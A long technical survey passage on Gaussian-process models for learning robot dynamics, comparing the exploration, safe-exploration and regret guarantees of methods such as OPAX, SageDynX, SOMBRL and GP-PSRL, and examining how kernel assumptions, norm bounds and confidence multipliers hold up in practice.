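Researchers have proved guarantees for three aims: learning a model that is accurate wherever the system can go, keeping a controller within safety limits while it learns, and earning as much reward as possible. The power to which γ_n is raised in a guarantee determines which kernels the guarantee covers. As before, the dynamics are fixed and the inputs stay in a bounded region.

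### Exploring without a task

OPAX (optimistic active exploration) learns a system's dynamics before anyone has specified a task. Ideally, it would choose for each run the policy whose transitions carry the most information about f. Sukhija and colleagues replace that amount with an upper bound that is easier to plan with. The determinant of a covariance matrix is at most the product of its diagonal entries, so a run with inputs x₁, …, x_H carries at most

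½ Σ_h Σ_j log(1 + σ_j²(x_h)/λ)

nats. Here j runs over the state coordinates, and the σ_j come from the model that the learner froze before the run. OPAX picks the policy with the highest expected value of this sum.

Each term of the sum can serve as the reward for one step, so an ordinary planner can maximise the sum. However, the sum ignores overlap in the information gained within a run. With λ = 0.01, a hundred steps at a single unexplored input score 231 nats for each output, although together they provide only 4.6 nats of information.

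The planner also needs the unknown f to predict where a policy will lead. OPAX uses the hallucinated controls of H-UCRL, which let the planner choose whichever next state within the error band βσ leads to the most uncertain inputs.

### From visited states to reachable states

The information gain limits σ only at inputs the system has visited, and a later task may require other inputs. The proof for OPAX addresses this by comparing policies. A policy's score for run k is the expected value of the sum above when the policy acts on the true system and σ comes from the model available before run k.

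1. Variances never increase. For any policy, the score after all N runs is therefore at most the average of its scores for runs 1 to N.
2. Its score for run k is at most that of the best exploration policy for run k.
3. OPAX may miss the best policy because f is unknown. But its plan is optimistic, so the shortfall is at most the planned score of its own policy minus the true score. With Gaussian noise, the change-of-measure lemma limits this difference to a multiple of βH times the sum of ‖σ‖ over the states that the run visits.
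4. Only visited inputs are left in the bound. The information gain limits the sum of ‖σ‖ over all runs, and dividing by N gives the result.

With probability at least 1 − δ, after N runs,

max over policies of E[ max over x in the run of ½ Σ_j σ_j²(x) ] ≤ O(β_n H^(3/2) √(γ_n/N)).

The printed factor of H^(3/2) does not account for freezing the model during a run. A crude correction for this raises it to H². The maximum on the left includes policies the learner has never tried, so the guarantee extends to tasks that have not yet been specified.

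The bound on the variance falls as 1/√N, up to factors of γ, which is slower than the 1/n rate for a learner that can observe any input. The rate is slower because the shortfall in step 3 is proportional to σ rather than σ². For linear and RBF kernels, ignoring logarithms, halving the largest σ takes four times as much data with free choice of inputs and sixteen times as many runs under the OPAX guarantee.

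Sukhija and colleagues conclude that if the bound goes to zero, σ goes to zero at every reachable input, meaning every input that some policy reaches with positive probability density. Their proof treats a positive density as a positive probability, which is wrong for a single point, but the argument can be fixed because σ is continuous. If σ stayed above some level at one input, it would stay above half that level in a small ball around it, and the policy enters that ball with positive probability.

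Convergence can be extremely slow at rarely visited inputs. If the best policy for reaching a region gets there in one run out of a thousand, the upper bound on the variance there is a thousand times larger than for a region reached in every run. Gaussian gusts also give every region some chance of being reached, including regions that no real pendulum will ever enter.

### Gaussian and sub-Gaussian noise

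Since β_n grows like √γ_n, the Gaussian bound is of order γ_n/√N for a fixed horizon. It goes to zero if γ_n² grows more slowly than N, which holds for linear and RBF kernels and for Matérn kernels with ν > d/2.

For sub-Gaussian noise, β_n^H replaces β_n, as in the bound for H-UCRL. Sukhija and colleagues therefore assume polylogarithmic growth of γ in this version, which is enough for every horizon. With λ fixed, a Matérn kernel would need ν > Hd/2. (A corollary in their appendix states the Gaussian bound for sub-Gaussian noise, but the lemma it rests on has the factor β_n^H in that case.)

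A stricter condition appears once someone uses the model for a task. Sukhija and colleagues consider a cautious planner, which picks the policy with the lowest cost under the worst plausible model. With Gaussian noise and bounded costs, its cost exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most order

β_n^(3/2) H^(11/4) (γ_n/N)^(1/4).

The fourth root appears because the error in the predicted cost is proportional to σ, and the exploration theorem bounds σ². Substituting √γ_n for β_n gives γ_n/N^(1/4), so γ_n⁴ must grow more slowly than N. For Matérn kernels this requires ν > 3d/2, or ν > 6 when d = 4. With ν = 5/2, the theory guarantees that OPAX eventually learns the dynamics, but not that the cautious planner eventually finds a near-optimal policy.

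The number of runs required is again discouraging. If we use the relative entropy argument in step 3, the bound falls below the largest possible score once N exceeds roughly β_n² M_N/λ, where M_N is the model complexity. This condition is the same as for reward, so for the linear pendulum model with runs of 50 steps it again takes about 34 million runs.

### OPAX in simulation

On the pendulum, Sukhija and colleagues sampled transitions from the reachable region and recorded the largest σ among them after each run, for ten random seeds. They compared OPAX with random torques and with two simpler planners that also target uncertain inputs, one using the mean prediction and the other using randomly sampled predictions. With GP models, all three planners reduced the largest σ faster than random torques did, but OPAX's optimism made no visible difference. With ensembles of neural networks, OPAX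 reached slightly lower uncertainty than the other two planners.

They then tested the learned models on eight tasks, including swinging up the pendulum, driving a car up a hill and making the simulated Half-Cheetah run forwards and backwards. Models learned from planned exploration did considerably better than those learned from random actions, which never solved the hill task. OPAX matched H-UCRL on the tasks H-UCRL had trained for, and did much better on three that were new to H-UCRL, which had explored only the states that mattered for its own reward.

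The largest test simulated a robot arm and four blocks, which together have a state with 58 coordinates. OPAX did at least as well as the best competing method at picking up, throwing and flipping blocks, but the comparison used only three random seeds. In this test, OPAX used a simplified planner that switches between the members of a neural network ensemble.

Only the pendulum tests included GPs, and all of those tests used a constant multiplier of 2. The theoretical multiplier for a linear model with λ = 0.01 is already 7.8 after 1,000 transitions. The experiments therefore support planning towards uncertainty, but they provide little evidence about the rate in the theorem or the need for optimism.

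### Turning information gain into a number of runs

Exploration can stop once the model is accurate enough, and γ_n limits how long that takes. Let w(x) = 2β_n σ(x) be the full width of the error band at x, and suppose that every run so far has contained at least one input with w ≥ ε. Choose one such input from each run. The variance there was at least ε²/(4β_n²), and the model that planned the run already contained all the earlier chosen inputs, so freezing the model causes no loss. After m runs, the counting argument for uncertain transitions gives

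m ≤ 2γ_m / log(1 + ε²/(4β_n²λ)), with n = mH.

For small ε the right-hand side is close to 8λβ_n²γ_m/ε². If β_n²γ_m grows more slowly than m, only finitely many m satisfy the inequality, so a run eventually finds no such input. Because β_n² grows like γ_n, this growth condition again requires ν > d/2 for a Matérn kernel.

For the linear pendulum model with λ = 0.01, R = 0.1, B = 1, δ = 0.05 and runs of 50 steps, a width of ε = 0.1 gives a limit of about 20,000 runs, or 14 hours of motion at 20 transitions per second. The limit is far below 34 million because it assumes that every run finds an uncertain input if one remains, but a learner can't simply steer to such an input when the dynamics are unknown.

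### Safe exploration without resets

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem for a system that must never violate its constraints and is not reset between runs. Suppose the pendulum's bearing breaks above a certain angular velocity. The engineer knows that small swings near the hanging position are safe and can specify a controller that keeps the pendulum there. This region is the safe set, and the learner must extend its knowledge outwards from it.

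Each plan has to meet two requirements:

- Under every plausible model, the system obeys the constraints throughout the plan and ends in the safe set.
- Under at least one plausible model, the plan reaches an input where w is at least some threshold ε_plan.

The first requirement keeps the run safe as long as the true f is among the plausible models, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The second makes the run informative whether or not it goes as planned. If the true path stays close to the planned one, the system arrives near the uncertain input. If it strays by more than the disturbances can explain, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the way, and w was large there too. Either way, the run contains an input with w ≥ ε, for a smaller threshold ε. Exploration ends when no plan meets both requirements.

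The limit on the number of runs has the same form as the one above:

m/(β_n² γ_n) ≤ C₁/ε², with C₁ = 8H/log(1 + H/λ).

(Prajapat and colleagues write β for the square of the multiplier.) In the pendulum example, this version allows tens of millions of runs instead of 20,000, because it counts the information from all transitions, multiplies by a constant nearly proportional to H, and uses the straight-line bound on the logarithm, which is loose when the variances are far below λ.

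The guaranteed accuracy depends on ε_plan, which can be much larger than ε:

ε_plan = ε + L_w (ε + η) Σ (L + L_w)^h, with h running from 0 to H − 1.

Here η is the size of the largest possible disturbance, and L_w is the Lipschitz constant of w under the policy. With L = 1, L_w = 0.1 and H = 50, ε_plan is about 117ε + 116η. Even without disturbances, ε = 0.1 guarantees only that w is below 11.7, which is useless for a function whose values lie between −1 and 1. If L + L_w = 0.9 instead, ε_plan is at most 2ε + η for any horizon.

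Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that their bound grows exponentially with the horizon when L > 1, whereas Kakade and colleagues' bound for LC³ grows polynomially. They attribute the difference to the assumptions. For a linear system with quadratic costs, the LC³ theorem's condition on costs requires a stabilising policy, which corresponds to L < 1, and Prajapat and colleagues' bound is then polynomial too.

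They also assume that a single L_w holds for all time. Since w = 2β_n σ and β_n grows, the slope of w can keep growing at the edge of the explored region. If L_w grows in proportion to β_n, then ε_plan contains β_n^H, and the theory again needs polylogarithmic growth to cover every horizon.

When exploration ends, the learner can certify every policy that is safe with a small margin and connected by a continuous path of safe policies to one it could certify at the start. A cautious learner cannot avoid this restriction. For example, if every gradual change from small swings to full rotations passes through policies that would break the bearing, it never finds out whether fast rotations at a steady speed are safe.

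### Stopping when the task is solved

Exploring everything is wasteful if there is only one task. Prajapat and colleagues therefore propose SageDynX. Before each new plan, it computes the highest reward that any plausible model allows and a reward that some certifiably safe policy is sure to earn. The algorithm stops once the gap between the two is small enough. Otherwise, it looks for another uncertain input, preferably close to the path with the highest optimistic reward. It replans as soon as it has useful data, and always keeps a safe route back without having to take it. The limit on the number of runs carries over, although the proof also requires an accurate model inside the safe set from the start.

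SageDynX was tested on a simulated drone with a six-dimensional state and a simulated racing car with a four-dimensional one. Both had to follow a reference path within constraints, and regret was the distance from the position of a controller given the true dynamics. One baseline never updated its model. Another explored for the first 500 steps with the drone, or 1,000 with the car, before pursuing the task. Over ten seeds, the regret of SageDynX was about a tenth of the baselines' regret. It rose at first, while the algorithm collected data, and then levelled off. Computing a control sequence for the car took 32 milliseconds on average, fast enough for real-time use.

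### How many samples any method needs

Prajapat and colleagues also prove a lower bound by reducing the problem to a bandit. Let the next state depend only on the action, and let the reward be the next state. Choosing actions is then the same as searching for the maximum of an unknown function, and the lower bounds of Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher apply. For an input of dimension d, any method that guarantees a reward within ε of the best needs at least the following number of samples, up to constants:

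- RBF kernel: (λ/ε²) (log(B/ε))^(d/2)
- Matérn kernel: (λ/ε²) (B/ε)^(d/ν)

For the RBF kernel, the logarithm has exponent 2d in the upper bound for SageDynX and d/2 in the lower bound. Prajapat and colleagues describe this as a match up to logarithmic factors. With d = 4, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, those factors amount to about 9,500.

The gap is much wider for Matérn kernels. If β_n² and γ_n both grow like n^(d/(2ν+d)), the upper bound is of order ε^(−2(2ν+d)/(2ν−d)). With d = 4 and ν = 5/2, this is ε^(−18), compared with ε^(−3.6) in the lower bound. Halving the tolerance ε multiplies the upper bound by 262,144 and the lower bound by about 12. The exponents differ only because the confidence multiplier β_n grows with n.

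### Regret bounds compared

An algorithm that only has to earn reward can ignore states that don't matter for reward. The next table compares five regret bounds for n = NH transitions, leaving out logarithms. The last column gives the factor by which n must grow to halve the bound on the average regret when d = 4 and ν = 5/2.

| Algorithm | Order of the bound | True function f | Condition on ν | Data needed to halve the bound |
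|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and Gopalan's optimistic algorithm | L γ√n | fixed, norm at most B | ν > d/2 | 262,144 times |
| LC³ | H γ√n | fixed, bounded norm | ν > d/2 | 262,144 times |
| SOMBRL | γ^(3/2) √n | fixed, norm at most B | ν > d | no amount is enough |
| RL-GPS | √(γn) | drawn from a GP | ν > 1 | 12 times |
| GP-PSRL | H √(γn) | drawn from a GP | any ν > 0 | 12 times |

In the first row, L is a problem-dependent factor that includes some dependence on the horizon, and γ is the information gain of a single GP for all state coordinates. For f drawn from a GP, Chowdhury and Gopalan give a bound with only √γ next to √n, but it also has a factor that is exponential in an information gain. In a table, Flynn and colleagues give the exponent as the gain from one run, but in their text they give it as the gain from all the data. The bound would be useful only with the first exponent,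 and even then the factor could be enormous. For the linear pendulum model, the limit on the information from a run of 200 steps is 17 nats per coordinate, and e^17 is about 24 million.

SOMBRL has the weakest rate in the table but is the easiest to run. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, plan with the mean prediction μ alone and add a bonus for uncertainty to the reward:

Σ [ r(s_h, a_h) + c_n ‖σ(s_h, a_h)‖ ].

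If c_n grows like √γ_n, then with high probability the planned total is at least the true expected reward for every policy simultaneously. The algorithm is therefore optimistic without hallucinated controls or a search over models.

The extra √γ comes from the bonus. When the dynamics in the plan are slightly wrong, the resulting error is proportional to the range of everything the planner adds up. That now includes the bonus, which is of order √γ_n, so the bound gains a factor of √γ_n on top of those from β_n and the sum of standard deviations. R-OMBRL and SW-OMBRL, the learners for changing dynamics, plan with the same kind of bonus, and their bounds contain the same power of γ. SOMBRL scales well in practice. On a real radio-controlled car, it learned a difficult parking manoeuvre in 20 runs.

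### Posterior sampling with one factor of √γ

GP-PSRL, the algorithm that Flynn and colleagues analyse, draws one function f̃ from the posterior before each run, computes the best policy for f̃ as if f̃ were the true function, and follows that policy. It then updates the GP with the new transitions. It uses no bonus or error band. Policies vary a lot from run to run while the posterior is wide, and vary less as it narrows.

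The analysis covers regret averaged over true functions f drawn from the prior. Given the data before a run, f and f̃ have the same distribution. The best possible reward under f therefore has the same expected value as the best possible reward under f̃, and the chosen policy achieves the latter by definition. So the expected regret of a run equals the expected difference

(reward of the chosen policy under f̃) − (reward of the same policy under f).

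This step replaces optimism. For Gaussian noise and rewards of absolute value at most r_max, exchanging f̃ for f one step at a time limits the total difference to

(H r_max/√λ) · E Σ ‖f̃(x_i) − f(x_i)‖,

plus a term of order H√n. The sum runs over the inputs that the system visits.

For one output at a fixed input, f̃(x) − f(x) is normally distributed given the data, with standard deviation √2 σ(x). This need not hold at the visited inputs, because later states in a run depend on f. If it did, the expected sum would be a constant times the sum of the σ(x_i), and a single √γ would follow immediately. Flynn and colleagues point out that Fan and Ming (2021) overlooked the dependence of later states on f in an earlier proof for posterior sampling.

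Their own proof deals with it in three steps:

1. Cover the ball that contains the states with a fine grid, and replace each visited input by the nearest grid point.
2. At each grid point, divide the difference between f̃ and f by σ. As in a union bound over a grid, the largest of these ratios is of order √(d log n).
3. Use chaining to bound how much f and f̃ can vary between an input and its grid point. With a fine enough grid, this part is negligible even for rough Matérn functions.

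The factor √(d log n) takes the place of the frequentist multiplier, which grows like √γ_n. The sum of standard deviations contributes the only remaining √γ_n, and the regret is at most of order

H √(d γ_n n log n).

For a linear kernel, √γ_n is of order √(d log n), so the substitution would not improve the bound, and the theorem doesn't cover linear kernels on an unbounded state space anyway. For a Matérn kernel, the substitution replaces a power of n with a logarithm, which is why the regret per run tends to zero for every ν > 0.

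Nobody knows whether √(γn) is the best possible rate, and Flynn and colleagues know of no lower bound for average regret in this setting. In bandits with a one-dimensional action, average regret grows like √n up to a factor of √(log n), even for kernels whose information gain grows faster than log n, so √(γn) overstates how fast regret grows in that case. A proof for a fixed f would also need a new idea, because f and f̃ would no longer have the same distribution.

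### What expected information gain adds

In Flynn and colleagues' theorem, γ is the expected information gain from the inputs that GP-PSRL visits, counting only the cases in which those inputs stay in the ball. It can be far smaller than the maximum information gain.

If GP-PSRL held the pendulum at a single input, a million observations there with λ = 0.01 would provide only 9.2 nats of information. The inputs vary more than this in Pendulum-v1 because every run starts from a random position. But once the policy has settled, the torque is a function of the state, so the inputs lie on a two-dimensional surface instead of a three-dimensional one. If that function is smooth, the growth exponent for ν = 5/2 drops from 3/8 to 2/7.

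Flynn and colleagues don't prove such a reduction. Their explicit rate for a Matérn kernel, n^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)), still uses the maximum gain. Proving a smaller rate would require showing which states the system visits most, and that depends on how well the algorithm learns. Kakade and colleagues also use an expected gain, but they take the largest value that any algorithm could produce, so their bound doesn't shrink when LC³ stops exploring.

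### A bound without noise in the transitions

RL-GPS is another form of posterior sampling. Bayrooti and colleagues model the reward and the next state with one multi-output GP, draw both functions from the posterior before each run, and compute the best policy for the draw by working backwards from the last step. Their transitions have no random disturbance, so the proof can't compare overlapping distributions. It relies on the smoothness of the value function V, the reward still to come from each state. If the gradient of V is at most u₁ and its second derivative at most u₂, then using the predicted next state instead of the true one changes V by at most

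u₁ β‖σ‖ + ½ u₂ β² ‖σ‖².

This β applies to functions drawn from a GP and grows only like √(log n), so the regret is of order √(γn) with high probability, without a factor of H.

The bound can still depend on the horizon, because u₁ can grow with it. If the dynamics multiply small differences by 1.1 at each step and the reward has slope 1, the slope of V over 50 steps can reach 1,164. Assuming that V has a second derivative is also restrictive, because V is a maximum over actions and usually has a kink at states where two different strategies are equally good, such as swinging the pendulum left first or right first.

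### RBF and Matérn kernels in experiments

Smoother kernels have lower information gain, so if lower information gain makes learning easier, they should lead to less regret. Bayrooti and colleagues tested this on systems drawn from a GP, with a two-dimensional state, a one-dimensional action and 20 steps per run. Over 1,000 runs and 200 random systems, regret was lowest with the RBF kernel, higher with a Matérn kernel of ν = 5/2 and highest with ν = 3/2.

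Flynn and colleagues found the same order for GP-PSRL on a navigation task with two state coordinates and two action coordinates, over 100 runs of 20 steps and 20 seeds. The growth of regret matched the theoretical exponents quite closely. These are 0.90, 0.79 and 0.72 for ν = 1/2, 3/2 and 5/2, and 0.50 for the RBF kernel up to logarithms. Regret also grew roughly in proportion to H. This is weak evidence for the exact exponents, because between step 20 and step 2,000, the last step, regret with exponent 0.79 grows by a factor only about a third larger than regret with exponent 0.72.

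In both experiments, the learner's kernel matched the one that generated the system. The systems drawn with an RBF kernel were smoother and easier to learn, so these results don't show that the RBF kernel is the better choice for a given robot.

Bayrooti and colleagues also ran tests where the system didn't come from the learner's prior. An agent had to find a small target on a square, either in the open or through a maze, and earned a reward only within 0.1 of it. Here the order reversed, and regret grew faster with the RBF kernel than with the Matérn kernels. They attribute this to the RBF kernel's strong smoothness assumption, which makes the model adapt slowly when the true functions change abruptly. The RBF kernel has the better regret bound, but that bound assumes the functions come from the RBF prior, which they did not in these tasks.

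## What the assumptions exclude and how the models behave in practice

Bayrooti and colleagues attribute the RBF kernel's weaker results in the maze to its smoothness assumption. The same assumption keeps the kernel's information gain low, because the kernel gives almost no prior variance to high frequencies. For the same reason, a function with a finite RKHS norm can contain almost no high-frequency variation. *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* traces both the information gain and the limit on functions to the decay of the spectral density for six families of kernels. The assumptions that give fast rates therefore allow only a narrow class of functions, which excludes many mechanical systems.

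### Contact, friction and saturation

For functions on the whole input space, the squared RKHS norm is

∫ |F(ξ)|² / s(ξ) dξ,

where F is the Fourier transform of f and s is the kernel's spectral density. For the RBF kernel, 1/s grows like exp(2π²ℓ²|ξ|²), so the norm is finite only if F falls extremely fast. As van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011), in *Information Rates of Nonparametric Gaussian Process Methods*, point out, every function in this space is analytic. The values of an analytic function in any small region determine it everywhere, so it can't be constant in one region and vary in another.

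The pendulum breaks this rule at its velocity limit, where the next angular velocity is exactly 8 over a whole region of inputs. Contact is similar, since the ground exerts no force on a robot's foot until they touch. Dry friction changes abruptly when the direction of motion reverses. In all these cases f has infinite norm for an RBF kernel of any lengthscale, so no choice of B makes the frequentist assumption true.

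Matérn kernels are less strict, but they don't solve the problem either. Their RKHS consists of functions with about ν + d/2 square-integrable derivatives. (Van der Vaart and van Zanten give ν + ½, which is correct for one input.) A corner such as the velocity limit has fewer than 3/2 derivatives in this sense, so a function with such a corner has a finite norm only if ν < (3 − d)/2. The pendulum's inputs are three-dimensional, so ν would have to be negative, but Matérn kernels require ν > 0.

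Kernels with spectral densities like exp(−τ|ξ|^p) and p < 1 allow a function to be flat in one region and not in another. But every function in their RKHS has derivatives of all orders, which rules out corners.

### How slowly an RBF model learns them

A GP can still learn a function outside its RKHS. Van der Vaart and van Zanten study a fixed true function with b derivatives, Gaussian noise, and inputs either set in advance or drawn independently. With a Matérn kernel, the typical error falls at least as fast as n^(−min(ν, b)/(2ν+d)), provided min(ν, b) > d/2 when the inputs are random. This rate is the best possible when ν = b, and is slower when the kernel is rougher or smoother than the true function.

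With an RBF kernel of fixed lengthscale, their upper bound shrinks only as (log n)^(−(b/2−d/4)), for b > d/2. For d = 3 and b = 5/2, halving the Matérn bound with ν = 5/2 takes about nine times as much data, whereas halving the RBF bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 transitions to 10¹².

The slow rate comes from the posterior itself, not from the proof. For a broad class of finitely smooth functions, van der Vaart and van Zanten show that the posterior gives almost no probability to functions within (log n)^(−l) of the truth, for some constant l. σ still falls as usual, because it doesn't depend on the outputs. Between 1,000 and a million transitions, the average σ falls by a factor of about 32, ignoring logarithms, while an error proportional to 1/log n only halves. So a small γ_n means that σ falls quickly, but whether the model is also accurate depends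 on f.

The RBF model does badly because its RKHS norm penalizes high frequencies so heavily. Functions in the RKHS can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as we like, but the norm of an approximation that uses frequencies up to K grows roughly like exp(π²ℓ²K²). Halving the misfit at a corner requires roughly doubling K, which raises this factor to the fourth power, say from 10 to 10,000. With n transitions, the data can support a norm of only about √n times the error, so K grows like √log n.

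### What a small misfit costs

If f is close to a function that does satisfy the assumptions, the error bound degrades gradually. Write f = h + g, where h has norm at most B and |g| is at most ε everywhere. The prediction is a weighted sum of outputs, so g adds at most ε + ε Σ|α_i| to the error. The identity σ² = b² + λ Σ α_i² and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limit this to

ε + ε √(n/λ) σ(x).

Averaged over the path, a misfit of ε adds at most ε(1 + √(C γ_n/λ)) to the error bound. For the linear pendulum model with n = 1,000 and λ = 0.01, the factor multiplying ε is about 31, so a misfit of 0.01 adds at most 0.31 to the bound on the average error, which is 0.73 without misfit. Unlike the rest of the bound, this part does not fall with more data.

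A low information gain helps here because the misfit is multiplied by √γ_n, but a kernel with a low information gain also tends to leave a larger misfit.

Van der Vaart and van Zanten recommend an adaptive lengthscale as the remedy for the RBF kernel. They cite their earlier result that a suitable random lengthscale gives the best possible rate, up to logarithms, for any b > 0. By a rough calculation, however, adapting the RBF kernel to a finitely smooth function loses the polylogarithmic growth of its information gain. A model with lengthscale ℓ has to estimate about ℓ^(−d) directions, which adds a squared error of ℓ^(−d)/n, and it misses variation of squared size ℓ^(2b). The two errors balance at ℓ = n^(−1/(2b+d)). The number of directions is then n^(d/(2b+d)), which is the growth rate for a Matérn kernel with ν = b.

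### The norm bound and the noise scale

Even when f has a finite norm, someone must supply the bound B on that norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that engineers can't currently derive such a bound from what they typically know about a system. Data alone don't give an upper bound either. The norm of the smoothest function through noise-free data is a lower limit on the norm of f, but f could have a narrow bump between the data points that makes its norm far larger.

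Most tests of a wrong B use SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a controller by trial and error, trying only settings whose lower confidence bound on performance is above a safety threshold. SafeOpt models the controller's performance instead of the dynamics, but its error bound is of the same kind. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, ran SafeOpt on a function of norm 5. With B = 25 it explored so cautiously that it missed the optimum, and with B = 1 it tried unsafe settings.

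The proposed alternative estimates the norm bound B while the algorithm runs and, like the earlier *PACSBO* (2024), uses local norms. It generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data so far, sorts them by norm, discards a few of the largest and uses the largest remaining norm as B. In 200 tests with true norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too low twice. On a real Furuta pendulum, which is balanced by a rotating arm, the method improved a controller over 30 iterations without an unsafe trial.

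The guarantee assumes that the norm of f comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this is essentially a Bayesian assumption. The 200 test functions were also random sums of kernels, much like the functions the method generates, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of systems.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) instead bases safety on a known Lipschitz constant and a known limit on the noise. A Lipschitz constant is a maximum rate of change, which an engineer can more easily relate to physical quantities such as the largest torque. The engineer may still not know the constant, and can't rely on trials to estimate it if those trials already have to be safe.

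The noise scale R matters as much as B. The error bound allows the model's λ to differ from the true noise variance, but R has to be large enough for the real disturbances. For the linear pendulum model with n = 1,000 and R = 0.1, the multiplier was 7.8. If the gusts are twice as strong, R has to be 0.2 and the multiplier has to be 14.7.

### A lengthscale fitted to the same data

In practice, people usually fit the lengthscale to the same data that the model uses for prediction. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2019) explains why this can fail. A GP with an RBF or Matérn kernel assumes that f varies at a similar rate everywhere. Suppose f is almost linear except for one narrow bump, and the first data miss the bump. The fitted lengthscale is then too long and σ is too small around the bump, so the learner does not sample there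 and never collects the data that would correct the lengthscale.

Averaging over many plausible lengthscales doesn't prevent this. In a one-dimensional test with a true lengthscale of 0.1, it overestimated the lengthscale by about a factor of two, and the search stayed at a local optimum. A prior that favoured short lengthscales was not enough to correct it.

In *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) measured how a mismatched lengthscale affects the error bound. They generated 50 functions from an RBF space with lengthscale 0.2. For each function, they fitted a GP with lengthscale 0.5 to 10,000 data sets of 50 observations each. At a permitted failure rate of 10%, the bound failed too often for 2 of the 50 functions. At 0.01%, it failed too often for 13. They found no excess failures when they generated the functions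 as random sums of kernels instead, so the outcome of such tests depends on how the functions are generated.

They also prove a bound that allows for a limited error in the kernel. The bound held in every repetition, but its average width was about 95, although the functions' values lie between −2 and 2.

A lengthscale that is too short is less dangerous, because the bound is still valid, though wider, once B is increased. B must increase because f has a larger norm in the RKHS of the shorter kernel, which Fiedler and colleagues overlook when they state that the original bound holds without any change. By a lemma that Berkenkamp and colleagues use, the norm grows by a factor of at most (ℓ_true/ℓ)^(d/2), so B must grow by the same factor. This factor is 4 if d = 4 and the lengthscale is half the true one.

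Berkenkamp and colleagues turn this asymmetry into an algorithm, A-GP-UCB. It slowly shortens the lengthscale and raises the norm bound:

ℓ_t = ℓ_0/g(t) and B_t = b(t) g(t)^d B_0,

where g and b start at 1 and grow without limit. Eventually the model's class of functions contains f, and the usual guarantee applies from then on. (The lemma requires only g^(d/2) in B_t, so g^d is more than necessary.)

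Faster growth of g and b makes the class large enough sooner but increases the regret bound afterwards. If g(t) = log t, the class is large enough after about 150 observations when the true lengthscale is a fifth of the initial guess, but only after about 22,000 when it is a tenth. For the RBF kernel, shortening the lengthscale by a factor of g multiplies the leading part of the regret bound by g^(3d/2), which is 64 for g = 2 and d = 4.

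In one test, the true norm was 4 and the initial guess was 0.25. Ordinary GP-UCB never converged, even with the correct lengthscale. A-GP-UCB found near-optimal inputs, even though its initial lengthscale was also ten times too long.

*Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2024) continues this work and brings the regret bounds closer to the optimal rate by a logarithmic factor. Two problems remain for robots. The error bound may be wrong until the function class has grown enough, so these methods don't guarantee that early trials are safe. Functions with corners are also outside the RBF function space at every lengthscale. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest adding rougher kernels over time, which would also help with functions less smooth than the RBF kernel assumes, but γ_n would again grow as a power of n.

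### Theoretical and practical multipliers

Most implementations replace β_n with a constant. Fiedler and colleagues list published versions of SafeOpt and related methods that use 2, 3 or 4, and in 2024 they tested the value 2. They generated 100 random functions of norm 10 and 10,000 data sets for each. On average, the band μ ± 2σ failed to contain the function for 27% of the data sets, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions. In a separate test on a single function, 2,862 of 10,000 SafeOpt runs evaluated an unsafe input.

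The band fails partly because a valid multiplier must be at least the norm bound B, which is 10 here. The inputs also covered only a quarter of the interval on which Fiedler and colleagues checked the band. Far from the data, σ is close to 1, so the band is about ±2, while the function may reach 10. Rescaling the outputs to unit variance first, as is common, reduces this mismatch. Even then, a multiplier of 2 gives only a pointwise band, and SafeOpt requires a uniform one.

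Using the information gain of the actual inputs instead of γ_n can keep the rigorous multiplier moderate. In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues computed multipliers between 4.2 and 5.0 for 50 observations, noise of standard deviation 0.5 and functions of norm 2. The band contained the function in every repetition, even at a permitted failure rate of 10%, so it was still wider than necessary for these functions.

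Those values are probably too low, however. The printed formula multiplies the noise term by R instead of R/√λ, and the version in the 2024 paper restores the division. If the model uses the true noise variance of 0.25, the corrected multiplier for the RBF kernel is at least 6.4 at a failure rate of 10% and at least 7.7 at 0.01%. The omission matters more in their control example, a mass on a spring with an unknown friction-like force and noise of standard deviation 0.01. There the printed formula gives a multiplier of at most 2.2, but with the division it is above 7. (The "friction" in this example is a random function from an RBF space, so it is much smoother than real dry friction.)

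For dynamics, the gap between theory and practice widens with the horizon. If a guarantee contains β^50, replacing the linear pendulum model's β of 7.8 with 2 changes the bound by a factor of about 10³⁰. A small β may well work in practice, as the OPAX simulations suggest, but the theorem no longer explains why.

### Sparse Gaussian processes

An exact GP stores an n × n kernel matrix. For a thousand runs of 200 steps, this matrix has 40 billion entries and takes about 320 gigabytes. Sparse GPs need less memory because they summarise the data or the kernel, and the effect on the theory depends on which one they summarise.

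One approach replaces the kernel with D fixed features, such as waves of selected frequencies. The summed variances are still capped, because the bound on γ_n for D fixed features still applies. Calibration may fail, however, since f usually has a part that the features can't represent. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) proves a uniform error bound for kernels approximated with such features, and gives an explicit limit on the projection error for its approximation of the RBF kernel. The uniform bound is computed from the observed data, which typically makes it less conservative than one based on γ_n.

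With too few features, σ can also become small in places without data. Observations in one region may determine all D weights, which leaves the model with no uncertainty elsewhere. Curi and colleagues cite this effect, known as variance starvation, as a reason approximate models may lead to too little exploration.

Another approach keeps only some of the transitions. The error bound of Fiedler and colleagues still holds for such a model if the kernel's parameters stay fixed, because the model is an exact GP with less data. However, the cap on the summed variances can fail. Suppose the system stays at one input for 10,000 steps with λ = 0.01, and the model keeps only the first observation. The variances along the path add up to about 100, whereas the cap for that path is 3.0. Sparse models that summarise the data in other ways need explicit limits on the errors in both μ and σ before either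 half of the argument applies.

### Neural network ensembles

For systems with many state coordinates or large data sets, researchers often use an ensemble of neural networks. They train several networks from different random starting weights and take the spread of their predictions as σ. Networks can learn sharp changes, such as contacts, without a choice of kernel, but no theorem relates their spread to their error. The networks may all extrapolate in the same wrong way, which makes σ small where the error is large.

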